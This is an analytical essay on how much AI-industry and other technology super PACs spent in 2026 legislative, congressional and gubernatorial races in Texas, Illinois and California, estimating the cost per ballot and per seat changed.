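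Political scientists and campaign finance experts disagree about how this kind of support affects policy. Brian Roberts of the University of Texas at Austin told The Texas Tribune that AI committees pick candidates who already agree with them: "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits." If so, the money adds few votes for the industry's position when those candidates were going to win anyway. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center expects a wider effect, because even legislators who received nothing may listen to an industry that can spend against them next time. Both were talking about Congress. Vandewalker is describing the *F* term from the first section, the value of votes that change out of fear. Giving $9,000 to a friendly incumbent seems unlikely to frighten other legislators much. Evidence that the company keeps a large reserve would frighten them more. ProPublica's *Forge the Future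 Project* puts the committee's total income at $2.8 million, twice the $1.4 million it has spent.

Access to politicians also loses value when they lose office or their majority. In November, Democrats won the state House for the first time since 2000, and three of the eight incumbents lost their seats: Lopez, Caroline Harris Davila and Lacey Hull. They were safe in March but held districts that Democrats were targeting. The other five will sit in the minority. Patrick lost too. Ashby, Cook and Ligon all won and will join a 19–12 Republican majority in the Senate, so the committee's better investments turned out to be in that chamber.

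The Democratic wave overcame large differences in campaign money. Representative Paul Dyson, a Republican whom Meta's committee did not list among its beneficiaries, raised more than $425,000 but lost by 309 votes to a challenger who had raised less than $10,000. Huffines raised almost seven times as much as Sarah Eckhardt, the Democratic nominee for comptroller, but lost to her by five points.

### Open seats in Congress

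Leading the Future, the network that wants lighter rules, concentrated on open congressional seats. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that the network's candidates won all three of its races on March 3, and that it spent about $500,000 or more in each. Chris Gober and Jessica Steinmann won nominations in Texas, and Laurie Buckhout won one in North Carolina, in a district whose new boundaries favour Republicans more than the old ones did.

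Republican primaries in three other Texas congressional districts drew between 66,000 and 81,000 ballots. If turnout was similar in Gober's and Steinmann's primaries, the network spent roughly $9 to $11 per ballot on Gober and $6 to $8 on Steinmann. Both amounts are several times what Meta spent per ballot in the state Senate races.

The evidence of influence is stronger for Gober than for Steinmann. The network's Republican arm, American Mission, accounted for nearly half of all advertising on his behalf in a crowded primary to succeed a retiring congressman. Steinmann had Trump's endorsement and won with 70% of the vote, more than 25,000 votes ahead of her nearest rival, according to ABC13's *LIVE* (2026), the Houston station's election-night coverage. With a lead that large, the $511,000 can explain little of her win.

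The network backed three more Texas candidates late in the first round or after it. American Mission spent $579,000 on Tom Sell's runoff after he had won 40% of the primary vote without the network's help, more than double any opponent's share. Jace Yarbrough became the nominee when his runoff opponent withdrew. The network spent $203,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, an incumbent, for the general election, which he won with 69% of the vote.

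Public First's committees took on harder races. Its Republican committee, Defending Our Values, spent almost $480,000 on Carlos De La Cruz before the first round. Despite Trump's endorsement, De La Cruz came second to John Lujan, a state representative endorsed by Abbott. The committee also spent about $234,000 on Alexandra Mealer. She and De La Cruz both advanced to runoffs. Public First's Democratic committee supported Colin Allred, a former congressman trying to unseat Representative Julie Johnson after redistricting forced her to run in a different district.

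Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* follows the spending through the rest of the year. It covers each side's super PACs together.

| Candidate | Side | Total AI-linked spending | November result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober (R) | Lighter rules | $748,000 | Won |
| Tom Sell (R) | Lighter rules | $579,000 | Won |
| Jessica Steinmann (R) | Lighter rules | $511,000 | Won |
| Nathaniel Moran (R) | Lighter rules | $203,000 | Won |
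| Jace Yarbrough (R) | Lighter rules | $129,000 | Won |
| Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Stronger safeguards | $1,490,000 | Democrat won the seat |
| Alexandra Mealer (R) | Stronger safeguards | $1,003,000 | Democrat won the seat |
| Colin Allred (D) | Stronger safeguards | $400,000 | Won |

Mealer's total includes $98,000 spent against Briscoe Cain, another Republican running for the same seat.

The side that favours lighter rules spent $2.2 million and won all five of its seats. The side that favours stronger safeguards spent $2.9 million and won one of three, and about 86% of its money went to the two candidates who did not reach Congress. This doesn't mean that one side's advertising worked better, because the races were not equally hard. De La Cruz and Mealer ran in districts that Republicans had redrawn to try to take them from Democrats, and the national swing was towards Democrats. Most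 of the candidates backed by the lighter-rules side needed only a nomination in a safe Republican seat. Wins in such races are weak evidence that the spending worked, as they are in Fairshake's record.

Allred's victory is harder to dismiss, because he unseated a sitting member of Congress. But he had represented much of the Dallas area, had run for the US Senate in 2024, and was already ahead in the first round. The committee had spent less than $150,000 on him by mid-March and spent much of the rest during the runoff.

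Few of these voters would have known that the advertising was connected to AI policy. The Houston Chronicle's *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026) found no mention of AI or data centers in the committee's advertisement for Hancock, which was about keeping taxes low. American Mission's television spot for Gober called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". Polls show that most voters are sceptical of AI and don't want data centers near them, so a committee has good reason to talk about something else. The winners can't claim that voters endorsed their views on AI, and an opponent might have hurt them by publicising the source of the money.

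The day's closest race involving AI money was in North Carolina, where Public First spent $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, an incumbent Democrat. The next day she led by just over 1,000 votes, with a recount expected. Without that help, she would have lost her lead if about 500 of her supporters had voted for her challenger. At $120 per voter, $1.6 million would move more than 13,000 people. Even at 20 times that cost per vote, the spending would have been enough to put her ahead. This race is therefore much more likely than any of Meta's victories in Texas to have been changed by money.

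## Illinois, March 2026: statewide, congressional and state House primaries

Illinois voted two weeks after Texas, and Meta's candidates lost three of the four state House primaries the company entered. Meta had given $750,000 to a new super PAC, Making Our Tomorrow, which supported four Democrats. Three were running for open seats, where money should most easily influence the result. Winning the primary would almost guarantee each of the four a seat, because their districts in and around Chicago are safely Democratic. No Republican filed to run in the 34th district.

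Meta had a stake in proposals before the legislature. *Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote* lists a tax on social media, a two-year suspension of tax incentives for data centers and restrictions on algorithms for minors. Meta's spending was not retaliation for SB 315, the state's AI safety law, which the governor did not sign until July. Other industries were also spending. Miller (2026), in *Unprecedented independent expenditures in state races*, counted $5.5 million in independent spending on state races, including the race for comptroller, by four days before the primary. Independent spending on legislative primaries was a little over $500,000 in 2024 and about $2 million in 2022.

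### Meta's four House candidates

| District | Candidate | Meta's spending | Ballots cast | Spending per ballot | Candidate's share | Strongest opponent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12th | Paul Kendrick | $230,000 | 18,342 | $12.54 | 47.5% | 23.8% |
| 13th | Adam Braun | $172,000 | 26,633 | $6.46 | 10.9% | 42.7% |
| 34th | Aja Kearney | $96,000 | 16,008 | $6.00 | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| 40th | Jaime Andrade | about $70,000 | – | about $2 to $5 | 44.3% | 55.7% |

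The amount for Andrade is an estimate. State records compiled in Follow the Money IL's *Making Our Tomorrow* put the committee's spending at $561,032 by March 9, and Illinois Election Data lists another $13,799 reported on March 31. Subtracting the other three candidates' shares leaves between $63,000 and $77,000 for Andrade. The spending per ballot assumes turnout in Andrade's district fell within the range of the other three. Some reports put the committee's spending at $750,000, the size of Meta's gift. The committee's federal tax filings, in ProPublica's *Making Our Tomorrow*, list $694,332 in expenditures through March, which may include overheads.

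Kendrick received the most from Meta and won by 4,359 votes. He would have lost if 2,180 of his voters had chosen the runner-up, so Meta's money could have decided the race if it won over a voter for about every $105 spent. That is close to the $120 per voter that the mail experiments suggest. For spending to have decided the Texas Senate races, each voter would have had to cost $14 or less. At $120 each, Meta's money would have won Kendrick about 1,900 voters, too few to change the result. He had worked in the Obama White House and on Governor JB Pritzker's campaign, and the departing representative, Margaret Croke, had endorsed him.

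### What the losers were up against

Braun, Kearney and Andrade each had seven or eight times as much money behind them as the opponent who beat them, according to totals in *Money can't buy me love* (Miller, 2026). Most of the outside money came from sources other than Meta. American Future, a committee funded by the betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel, spent several times as much as Meta on each of the three.

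Braun had once lobbied the legislature for DraftKings. Outside groups spent $784,000 promoting him or attacking his opponents, and his campaign had another $453,000, but he came fourth. The winner, Demi Palecek, had about $161,000, much of it from a committee co-founded by the activist David Hogg. Palecek, a National Guard member, had promised to refuse any deployment to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations.

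Palecek's campaign issued a press release attacking Braun for his support from gambling interests and from the "MAGA billionaire" Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, the Chicagoland Journal reported. Miller thinks Braun's past as a lobbyist hurt him, but nobody measured how much the link to Meta hurt him. *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026) quotes Brian Gaines, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, as saying that people are wary of the technology but "don't know what to think yet".

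American Future's attacks may have helped Palecek. They mainly targeted James O'Brien, who came second, and a voter who gave up on O'Brien could choose Palecek as easily as Braun. Attacking one opponent is a much less certain way to help a preferred candidate in a five-candidate race than in a two-candidate race.

Kearney had $752,000 in financial support, including $572,000 in outside spending. Her opponent, Cleopatra Cowley, had $108,000, most of it from INCS Action, a committee that supports charter schools. Cowley campaigns against gun violence and lost her daughter to it in 2013. Miller credits Cowley's win to an effective INCS Action advertisement and to local campaigning, some of it by state Senator Elgie Sims. Kearney also had local support, from Representative Marcus Evans and the Chicago Teachers Union.

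Andrade had held his seat since 2013. Outside groups spent more than $840,000 to keep him there, and his own campaign had about $1.3 million. His challenger, Miguel Alvelo-Rivera, had $268,000 and won by 11 points. The teachers' union backed Alvelo-Rivera, and Ballotpedia's *Miguel Alvelo Rivera* lists endorsements from two aldermen and several neighbourhood political groups. These allies gave him volunteers, which Miller considers a large part of his success. The union's support doesn't guarantee a win, since it was on the losing side in Kearney's race.

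Andrade's advertising may have made things worse. His campaign sent mailers claiming that Alvelo-Rivera, the director of an organisation for immigrant workers, stood with politicians who wanted more ICE activity in the district. In *Shenanigans!*, Miller (2026) called the mailers "bizarre attacks". Alvelo-Rivera told voters that the mailers misrepresented him, and many of them probably already knew his work.

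The losing campaigns also suggest that votes in small primaries can be expensive. Meta and American Future spent $474,000 promoting Braun, who received 2,915 votes, so each vote would have cost $163 even if their advertising had won him all of them. At $120 per vote, outside money would have won Kearney almost 4,800 votes, and she would have received only about 11% of the vote without it. That is hard to believe of a candidate backed by a large union and a sitting representative. At $36 per ballot, the extra money was probably achieving very little.

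Miller chose these races because the better-funded side lost, so they aren't a fair sample. IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard* lists seven wins for American Future in ten legislative races. By mid-March, American Future had spent $21 per ballot on Senator Emil Jones III, $22 on Shantel Franklin and $24 on Saba Haider, and all three won by at least 20 points. It spent about $23 per ballot on Braun. Four of its seven winners were incumbents, so this record has the same weakness as Fairshake's national record.

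### The statewide and congressional races

The same Democratic ballot included much larger contests. The table uses the official counts in Shaw Local's *Will County’s official March 2026 primary election results* (2026) and *DuPage and suburban Cook county’s official March 2026 primary election results* (2026).

| Office | Outside spending | Ballots cast | Spending per ballot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
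| US Senate | Fairshake, $10,000,000 against Juliana Stratton | 1,256,897 | $7.96 | Stratton won by 7.7 points |
| Comptroller | Common Ground Collective, $1,350,000 for Margaret Croke | 1,178,210 | $1.15 | Croke won by 2.0 points |
| Congress, 2nd district | Think Big, $1,430,000 for Jesse Jackson Jr. | 84,297 | $16.96 | Jackson lost by 11.5 points |
| Congress, 7th district | Fairshake, $2,479,000 against La Shawn Ford | – | about $27 to $35 | Ford won by 3.4 points |
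| Congress, 8th district | Think Big, $1,138,000 for Melissa Bean | 70,518 | $16.14 | Bean won by 4.7 points |

The range for the 7th district assumes 70,000 to 92,000 ballots, as in other contested Democratic congressional primaries around Chicago. Meta spent less per ballot on Braun and Kearney than Fairshake did on the Senate race. With another $31,000 in Kearney's district, Meta could have matched Fairshake's $7.96 per ballot.

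Reports of Fairshake's spending against Stratton differ, partly because some appeared before the campaign ended. Axios' *Crypto industry quietly powers negative campaign ads in Illinois* (2026) quoted her campaign's count of more than $7 million in advertising reservations in early March. Legis1 gives the total as $10,000,409, based on Fairshake's filing with the Federal Election Commission.

Fairshake's advertisements linked Stratton, the lieutenant governor, to a former House speaker convicted of corruption, and never mentioned cryptocurrency. Her campaign responded by accusing her main rival, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, of benefiting from a "MAGA super PAC". Krishnamoorthi spent more than $29 million on advertisements and led the polls for most of the race. But Stratton had Pritzker's endorsement and nearly $15 million in advertising from Illinois Future PAC, which Pritzker helped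 fund (Moore, 2026, *Eight takeaways from the Illinois primary election*).

Krishnamoorthi would have needed about 48,270 of Stratton's voters to win. Persuading them at $120 each would have cost another $5.8 million, more than half of what Fairshake had already spent. A union can often match an outside group's spending in a small primary, but doing so statewide took a billionaire governor, and few candidates have such an ally.

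The comptroller's race shows that outside money can matter in a statewide race if the result is close. Common Ground Collective, a committee fronted by the Chicago billionaire Michael Sacks, spent $1.35 million supporting Croke, who won by 23,134 votes. At $120 per vote, that money would have moved 11,250 voters, nearly as many as the 11,570 or so who would have had to switch to the runner-up for her to lose. But Croke also had endorsements from Pritzker and the Cook County party. In Texas, the candidate Meta backed for comptroller finished more than 30 points behind.

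### Punishment for a vote on regulation

Of the races on this ballot, Ford's comes closest to an example of a group targeting a legislator for supporting regulation. Ford had voted to regulate cryptocurrency as a state representative, and Schulte (2026), in *Super PACs funding many political ads ahead of Illinois primary election*, reported that Fairshake targeted him because of that position. Fairshake's ads raised a 2014 tax case instead. United Democracy Project, which is affiliated with the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, spent another $5 million in the district, mostly to support Ford's closest rival, Melissa Conyears-Ervin. Ford had the retiring congressman's endorsement and won with 23.8% of the vote in a crowded field.

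Fairshake also spent $817,000 against state Senator Robert Peters, another supporter of cryptocurrency regulation, in the 2nd district. Peters came third, 23,544 votes behind the winner, Donna Miller. The attacks could have caused his defeat only if they moved voters from him to Miller for less than $70 each. CBS News counts the 2nd district among three congressional districts where Fairshake's preferred candidate won, but a win is weak evidence of what the spending changed.

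Both legislators were running for Congress when Fairshake attacked them, so neither case shows how the money would have affected them in a state legislative primary. The cases show that an industry may wait until a legislator seeks higher office before retaliating. Legislators who hope to run for higher office may therefore have more to fear from a recorded vote than the cost of a state House race suggests.

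### AI money in two open congressional seats

Think Big, the Democratic arm of Leading the Future, won one race and lost one. It put $1.43 million into Jackson's campaign in the 2nd district and $1.14 million into Bean's in the 8th, according to the tracker Citation Needed. Both candidates were former members of Congress, so they were probably better known to voters than most candidates for an open seat.

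Jackson was a difficult candidate to help because he had pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013. An AIPAC-linked group spent $4.4 million on Donna Miller, about three times what Think Big spent on him. Brown also reported about $1 million in spending against Jackson by Jobs and Democracy, the Democratic arm of Public First, but the group's corrected filing shows that it spent nothing against him. It had filed notice of the spending on the day of a memorial service for Jackson's father, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson, and cancelled the campaign within days.

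Bean's victory is the strongest evidence on this ballot that AI money may have changed a result. She won by 3,325 votes, so Junaid Ahmed would have won the nomination if 1,663 of her voters had chosen him instead. Think Big's spending could have decided the race even if it took more than $680 to win over each of those voters. But an AIPAC-linked group also spent $3.9 million supporting Bean, and either group's money might have been enough without the other's.

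### The price of trying

A company can easily afford to enter Illinois state House races and still pay a lot for each result it changes. Making Our Tomorrow's four campaigns cost about $144,000 each. Fairshake's spending against Stratton would have paid for about 70 campaigns of that size, in a chamber with 118 seats. If Meta's money changed the result only in Kendrick's race, the company paid about $575,000 per seat changed, counting the three losses. If Kendrick would have won anyway, the money changed no results. If a campaign of this size typically raises a candidate's chances of winning by three percentage points, the cost per seat changed is $4.8 million.

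Illinois offers less evidence about removing incumbents over their votes. Miller reported that Meta had pledged to run only positive advertisements, and that none of the outside groups he tracked had attacked a sitting legislator by mid-March. He suggested the groups might be testing their methods before attacking incumbents, and thought legislators' dislike of primary opponents "could turn to fear". That fear would increase *F* in the targeting inequality.

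The two state legislators who lost their primaries, Andrade and Norine Hammond, both had far more money than their challengers. Hammond was a senior House Republican, and her party spent hundreds of thousands of dollars defending her. Joshua Higgins raised $54,000 and beat her by 25 points. His message suited Republican primary voters, while neighbourhood organisations backed Alvelo-Rivera. An outside group that wanted to unseat a legislator might do better to find a challenger like these than to buy more advertising for a weak one.

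## California, 2026: Assembly seats and the governor's race

Technology committees in California mostly chose local politicians who already had a following, then spent far more on some of them than Meta had spent on its Illinois candidates. Most of these candidates won. Assembly District 67, which covers parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties, is the best race for judging the effect of the spending because one candidate had polling from before most of the money arrived. In the same June primary, technology donors put a larger sum behind a candidate for governor, who came sixth.

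### Grow California and California Leads

Two committees that began work in early 2026, Grow California and California Leads, did much of the spending. Grow California gets most of its money from Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, and the venture capitalist Tim Draper. Larsen told The New York Times that he meant to put in $30 million of his own money and keep the committee going for several elections. Its founders call it a "counterforce" to organised labour, according to *The Astroturf Network Goes Statewide*, which Firstenberg (2026) wrote for the Phoenix Project, a group critical of technology money in politics. Meta and Google provided most of the money for California Leads.

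AI regulation was only one of these donors' concerns. Larsen was also angry about a proposed one-time 5% tax on billionaires, and Davisite (2026), a local blog, quotes him saying that whoever designed it had woken a "sleeping giant". A legislator who sides with business on taxes, labour law and technology is worth more to these donors than a single vote on an AI bill. They therefore probably spent more on one seat than they would have over AI alone.

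### District 67 from April to November

The seat was open because the incumbent, Sharon Quirk-Silva, had reached the legislature's term limit. The state Democratic Party, the Working Families Party and Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed Ada Briceño, a union leader and former hotel worker. In April her campaign's polling showed her well ahead of her closest Democratic rival, Mark Pulido, a city council member in Cerritos.

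Wolffe (2026) reports in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* that interest groups spent $9.2 million attacking Briceño and promoting Pulido between April 9 and the June 2 primary, or about $170,000 a day. More than half came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Pulido's own campaign spent another $600,000. Two local cardrooms (gambling businesses) spent $500,000 supporting Briceño, and nobody on her side came close to matching the $9.2 million.

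Firstenberg reports that California Leads spent more than $1.25 million supporting Pulido, and that Grow California spent more than $1 million on digital advertisements for him in mid-May alone and more than $1.4 million on advertisements against Briceño. Together, these come to about $3.7 million, or 40% of Wolffe's total.

Briceño had called for regulating AI. The advertisements for Pulido showed working people praising him and stressed his ties to the area, while his campaign talked about schools, affordable housing and public safety. The advertisements did not mention AI or the technology industry, so, as in Texas, few voters would have known from them that technology policy was at stake.

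Pulido advanced to the general election in Briceño's place and won the seat in November. Briceño told Wolffe that Pulido got through the primary "because of the $10 million that was spent against me".

### How a primary can settle the seat

California's top-two primary often sends one Democrat and one Republican to the November election, though it does not guarantee this. Even in a district where Democrats are the majority, a Republican can take one of the two places if the party's voters unite behind one candidate. Several Democrats then compete for the other place. The one who gets it is the favourite in November, because most Democratic voters will support the only Democrat left.

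Suppose 100,000 people vote in such a primary. The Republican gets 38,000 votes, the leading Democrat 30,000, a second Democrat 20,000, and other candidates share the remaining 12,000. If an outside group persuades 5,001 people to switch from the leading Democrat to the second, the second advances instead with 25,001 votes, about a quarter of the total. The group has probably chosen the district's next legislator by changing the minds of 5% of primary voters.

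A business-backed Democrat doesn't need a majority of Democratic voters, because independents and Republicans vote in the same primary. But the outside group has to pay to reach more kinds of voters.

When two Democrats advance, the contest and usually the spending continue until November. CalMatters' *Big Tech and Big Business are spending millions to block progressives* (2026) found that outside groups were putting millions of dollars that autumn into legislative races between a Democrat and a Republican in competitive districts, and between two Democrats with different views in safely Democratic ones. In a safe district where only one Democrat advances, a group has little reason to keep spending after June.

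### What the votes cost

Voters cast an average of about 99,000 ballots per Assembly district in the June primary. This estimate divides the total vote for lieutenant governor by the 80 districts. The June 9 count from the California Secretary of State (2026) implies that total was about 7.9 million. If turnout in District 67 was between 70,000 and 100,000, outside groups spent between $92 and $131 per ballot to help Pulido. The most expensive of the Illinois House campaigns cost around $36 per ballot.

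At the mail experiments' rough price of $120 per voter who switches, $9.2 million would have moved about 77,000 people, more than three-quarters of the voters in an average district. The real price must therefore have been much higher. If Briceño's lead was ten points, Pulido needed to win over about 5,000 of Briceño's supporters, and the outside groups paid about $1,840 for each one.

At $120 each, those 5,000 voters would have cost only $600,000. Perhaps the first $600,000 had most of the effect and the other $8.6 million added little. But donors can't know when they have spent enough, and a group that expects to lose narrowly would usually rather waste money than lose. Alternatively, votes in this race may have been expensive from the start, because a union network and the state party supported Briceño.

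The money may not have decided the race. The polling came from Briceño's campaign, and she has an interest in blaming her defeat on billionaires. An April lead can also disappear without outside spending, because many voters have not yet thought about a legislative primary. Pulido was an elected official with local support, and some undecided voters would have chosen him anyway.

The spending probably changed the result. Pulido was behind before it began, his opponent had better endorsements, and nothing else known about the race changed as much as the advertising did. In the Texas races, Meta mostly supported candidates who were already likely to win, which is the usual explanation for a committee's good record. That explanation does not apply here because the outside groups supported a candidate who was losing.

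In a nearby race, Jessie Lopez, a Santa Ana council member and labour organiser who also wanted to regulate AI, lost an Assembly primary by fewer than 1,000 votes, according to Firstenberg. Grow California had spent more than $1.1 million on advertisements against her. Those advertisements would have decided the race even if they turned away only one voter for every $1,100 spent, or about 1,000 voters. The two committees also supported David Penaloza, another Santa Ana official, and California Leads spent more than $820,000 on him. That money could have decided the race even if the attacks did not. With a margin this small, many other things could also have changed the result, such as better campaign material from Lopez.

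These campaigns may have kept two likely supporters of regulation out of the Assembly, but neither woman had voted on an AI bill as a legislator, so the campaigns weren't punishment for a recorded vote. An incumbent who has already won the district would probably be harder to defeat.

### The statewide total

Grow California spent $24 million on legislative races over the year and California Leads spent $17 million, mostly to help moderate Democrats against more left-wing ones. Wolffe reports that the two committees made 30% of all independent expenditures on legislative races, which implies a total of roughly $137 million by the election. Johnson and Kimelman had counted more than $128 million by October 29, compared with $74.2 million in 2022 and nearly $100 million in 2024.

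District 67 was an outlier. If outside groups had spent $9.2 million on each of the 80 Assembly seats, the total would have been $736 million.

Davisite reported in mid-June that the two committees had spent more than $14 million combined, so they spent roughly two-thirds of their $41 million after the primary. By Firstenberg's count, 11 of their 12 candidates advanced to November. Wolffe looked at a wider set of races, in which Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million, and found that at least nine Democrats backed by technology companies and other businesses won seats. One of the winners was Annalisa Perea, a Fresno council member who had help from a Meta-funded committee.

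Two days after the primary, Erika Smith's column *Tech Bet Big on California — and Voters Shrugged* (2026) called Big Tech the clear loser, though officials were still counting ballots in some of the best-known contests. The legislative results attracted less attention and were better for the tech donors. In *Silicon Valley spent big in California's primary election*, Madden (2026) quotes the political scientist Dan Schnur, who credited the donors with "a significant number of victories in legislative races" but called the day "a mixed bag".

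The number of winners is a poor measure of how many outcomes the money changed. The committees relied on detailed polling and chose candidates whom local voters already knew, so several would probably have won without help. Advancing from a top-two primary is also easier than winning an election, since second place is enough. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) cites political analysts who say that the technology super PACs mostly won by supporting Democrats in safe Democratic districts.

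Grow California and California Leads spent $4.6 million per changed seat if they changed nine results, or $13.7 million if they changed three. Both figures leave out what other groups spent on the same candidates, which was more than half of the total in District 67, so the cost to all the donors together was higher.

### The defeat in District 12

Jackie Elward, a union-backed council member from Rohnert Park, won Assembly District 12, north of San Francisco. A super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires had spent nearly $4 million supporting her Democratic opponent, Marin County supervisor Eric Lucan.

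Lucan came first in June with 26,874 votes (27.0%) to Elward's 21,798 (21.9%), according to a nearly complete count in the California Secretary of State's *State Assembly District 12* (2026). About 99,500 people voted. Each candidate did best in their home county. Lucan led 34.3% to 15.3% in Marin County, and Elward led 29.3% to 18.7% in Sonoma County, according to the Secretary of State. Just over half of the voters chose someone else, and in November they had to pick one of the two Democrats or skip the race.

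Lucan entered the second round 5,076 votes ahead, and voters who preferred a Republican or a moderate could be expected to lean towards him. He also had $4 million in outside money, about $40 for every ballot cast in June. At $120 per voter, that would have moved more than 33,000 people, a third of the June electorate. Elward could still have won only if she had otherwise been heading for a landslide. Lucan's supporters must have paid far more than $120 for each voter they won over.

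Elward made the spending an issue, telling voters that billionaires should have no part in the race. KQED reports that heavy outside spending defined the race from early on. Her union support also gave her personal contact with voters. While she was knocking on doors in Petaluma, a postal worker who recognised her from a rally and a union meeting told her he was proud to vote for her, and a mailer from an unfamiliar committee was unlikely to change his mind.

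Publicity about the donors does not explain the whole result, because Briceño also tried it and lost. She told voters that her opponents were "scared of this proud immigrant and labor leader". Wolffe concludes that the public's dislike of billionaires' spending did not carry over to most legislative races, although candidates and critics kept pointing to that spending.

Time may explain some of the difference. Most of the campaign against Briceño took place within eight weeks, while she was competing with several candidates for a place in November. After advancing from the primary, Elward had five months to tell voters who was paying for Lucan's advertisements. Her argument was also simpler in a two-person race, because voters who disliked Lucan's donors had only one other candidate to choose. But Elward also faced less than half as much outside money as Briceño did, which may have mattered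 more than what she said about it.

The two races together cost the outside groups about $13.2 million and gave them one seat.

### Matt Mahan's campaign for governor

Matt Mahan, the Democratic mayor of San Jose, entered the governor's race late, with enthusiastic support from Silicon Valley. He favoured more efficient government and opposed new taxes. His donors included the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, the venture capitalist Michael Moritz and the DoorDash chief executive Tony Xu.

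Reports of how much money he had behind him range from $15 million to more than $33 million because they count different things. CalMatters (2026) found that two independent committees spent nearly $22 million on advertisements for him. Firstenberg adds more than $13 million in direct contributions to his campaign, for a total of about $35 million. Madden gives more than $33 million from technology donors and super PACs. Mission Local (2026) used the $15 million figure, which excludes many donors and is close to the amount that the Washington Examiner's *Tech billionaires line up behind Xavier Becerra in California governor race* attributes to just over two dozen billionaires.

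Mahan came sixth with less than 4% of the vote. The table compares the spending for him with the Assembly races and with other money in the governor's race. The number of ballots for governor is estimated from the count for lieutenant governor, so the true spending per ballot in the governor's race was probably a little lower.

| Contest | Spending | Ballots cast in June | Spending per ballot | Result |
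|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly District 67 | $9.2 million by outside groups, for Pulido or against Briceño | about 70,000 to 100,000 | $92 to $131 | Pulido advanced, then won |
| Assembly District 12 | nearly $4 million by a super PAC, for Lucan | 99,500 | about $40 | Lucan advanced, then lost |
| Governor | nearly $22 million by outside groups, for Mahan | 7.9 million | $2.80 | Sixth |
| Governor | $195 million in advertising by Tom Steyer's campaign | 7.9 million | $25 | Third |

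Outside groups spent more than twice as much on Mahan as on District 67, but at most one-thirtieth as much per ballot. Spread evenly over the state, the $22 million spent on Mahan comes to $275,000 per Assembly district. If moving one voter takes $120, that money would have moved about 183,000 people, or 2.3% of those who voted.

This was far from enough to put Mahan in the top two. Steyer, a billionaire former hedge fund manager, missed the top two with 21.5%, according to El Reportero (2026), so the second-place candidate had at least that share. Even if Mahan had drawn all his new votes equally from the second- and third-place candidates, he would have needed about 920,000 more votes. At $120 each, those would have cost $110 million, about three times everything spent on his behalf.

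The comparison with District 67 supports the scale effect. It doesn't show that individual voters are easier to persuade in an Assembly race, because the two campaigns spent such different amounts per person. If anything, spending per vote in District 67 looks high, but outside groups could afford it because they needed so few votes.

### What else was different

Mahan and Pulido make a better comparison than most pairs because both were behind in April. Mahan was "languishing in the single digits" when donors increased their efforts that month, according to Bloomberg's *Billionaires Push Pick for Governor After Swalwell Scandal* (2026). Schnur said that technology donors had put a lot of money into campaigns that "were not going well anyway". But Pulido had one main Democratic rival to overtake, while Mahan was far behind several candidates, and a voter persuaded to abandon one of them might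 not choose him.

Mahan also faced far more competing money. By late May, Steyer had spent $195 million on the country's most expensive advertising campaign of the year, according to *Tom Steyer’s $195 million political advertising spend breaks record* (Blood, 2026). That was almost nine times what the independent committees spent on Mahan. Outside groups had put $79 million into the governor's race by the week before the primary, including spending for and against other candidates, according to San Jose Inside's *Follow The Money* (2026). In District 67, by contrast, outside groups on Pulido's side spent 18 times as much as the cardrooms spent on Briceño's.

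Steyer's defeat shows that more money would not necessarily have rescued Mahan. Voters may have grown tired of Steyer's constant advertising, as El Reportero suggests, but rival campaigns also attacked him, and many voters may have wanted someone who wasn't a billionaire. His advertising cost roughly $115 for each vote he received, so each vote the advertising gained him must have cost more than that.

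Voters could also learn about the race for governor from news coverage, whereas an Assembly primary rarely produces a story that most voters hear about. Eric Swalwell, a congressman who had narrowly led the polls, quit in April amid allegations of sexual assault, and the story made national news. His exit left many Democrats looking for a new candidate just as Mahan's donors were increasing their spending, but few of those Democrats chose Mahan.

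News coverage also made Mahan's connection to the industry hard to hide. Stories presented him as Silicon Valley's candidate from the day he announced, while Pulido's supporters could introduce him as a local council member. Firstenberg thinks the industry's unpopularity was a serious obstacle in statewide races, and that the committees succeeded in legislative races partly because they kept quiet about the industry. Nobody has measured how many votes Mahan lost because of the association. Donna Crane, a political strategist who teaches at San Jose State University, told the San Francisco television station ABC7 that there is not much good data on how voters decide.

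Candidate quality probably mattered too, though hindsight can make a losing candidate look worse. Mahan ran a large city but was little known elsewhere in the state and started late. The committees' legislative candidates needed to be known only in their own towns. Another of the donors' favourites, the technology entrepreneur Ethan Agarwal, had never held office. He raised more than $676,000 to challenge Representative Ro Khanna, a well-known incumbent, and finished fourth, behind Khanna and two Republicans. Khanna won more than 62% of the vote.

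Some donors quickly switched candidates after the primary. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Evan Spiegel, a co-founder of Snap, had supported Mahan, but each then gave the maximum $39,200 to Xavier Becerra, a former US health secretary. Technology donors do not always oppose politicians who regulate AI. Tan's political group, for example, claimed a victory for state Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, who was running for Congress.

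### Cheap next to a governor, expensive for one seat

A company has far more to gain from a friendly governor than from one friendly member of the Assembly, because the governor can veto bills. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that a California governor who was weak on industry accountability could save technology companies a lot of money across the states. Donors could reasonably back a candidate for governor even if the chance of winning were low.

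But the comparison also depends on how much the spending changed each candidate's chance of winning. If $22 million raised Mahan's probability of becoming governor by two percentage points, which seems high for someone who finished sixth, the cost per governorship changed was $1.1 billion. If $9.2 million raised Pulido's probability of winning from 20% to 70%, the cost per seat changed was $18.4 million, about one-sixtieth as much. These probabilities are guesses, and the true ratio could be several times larger or smaller.

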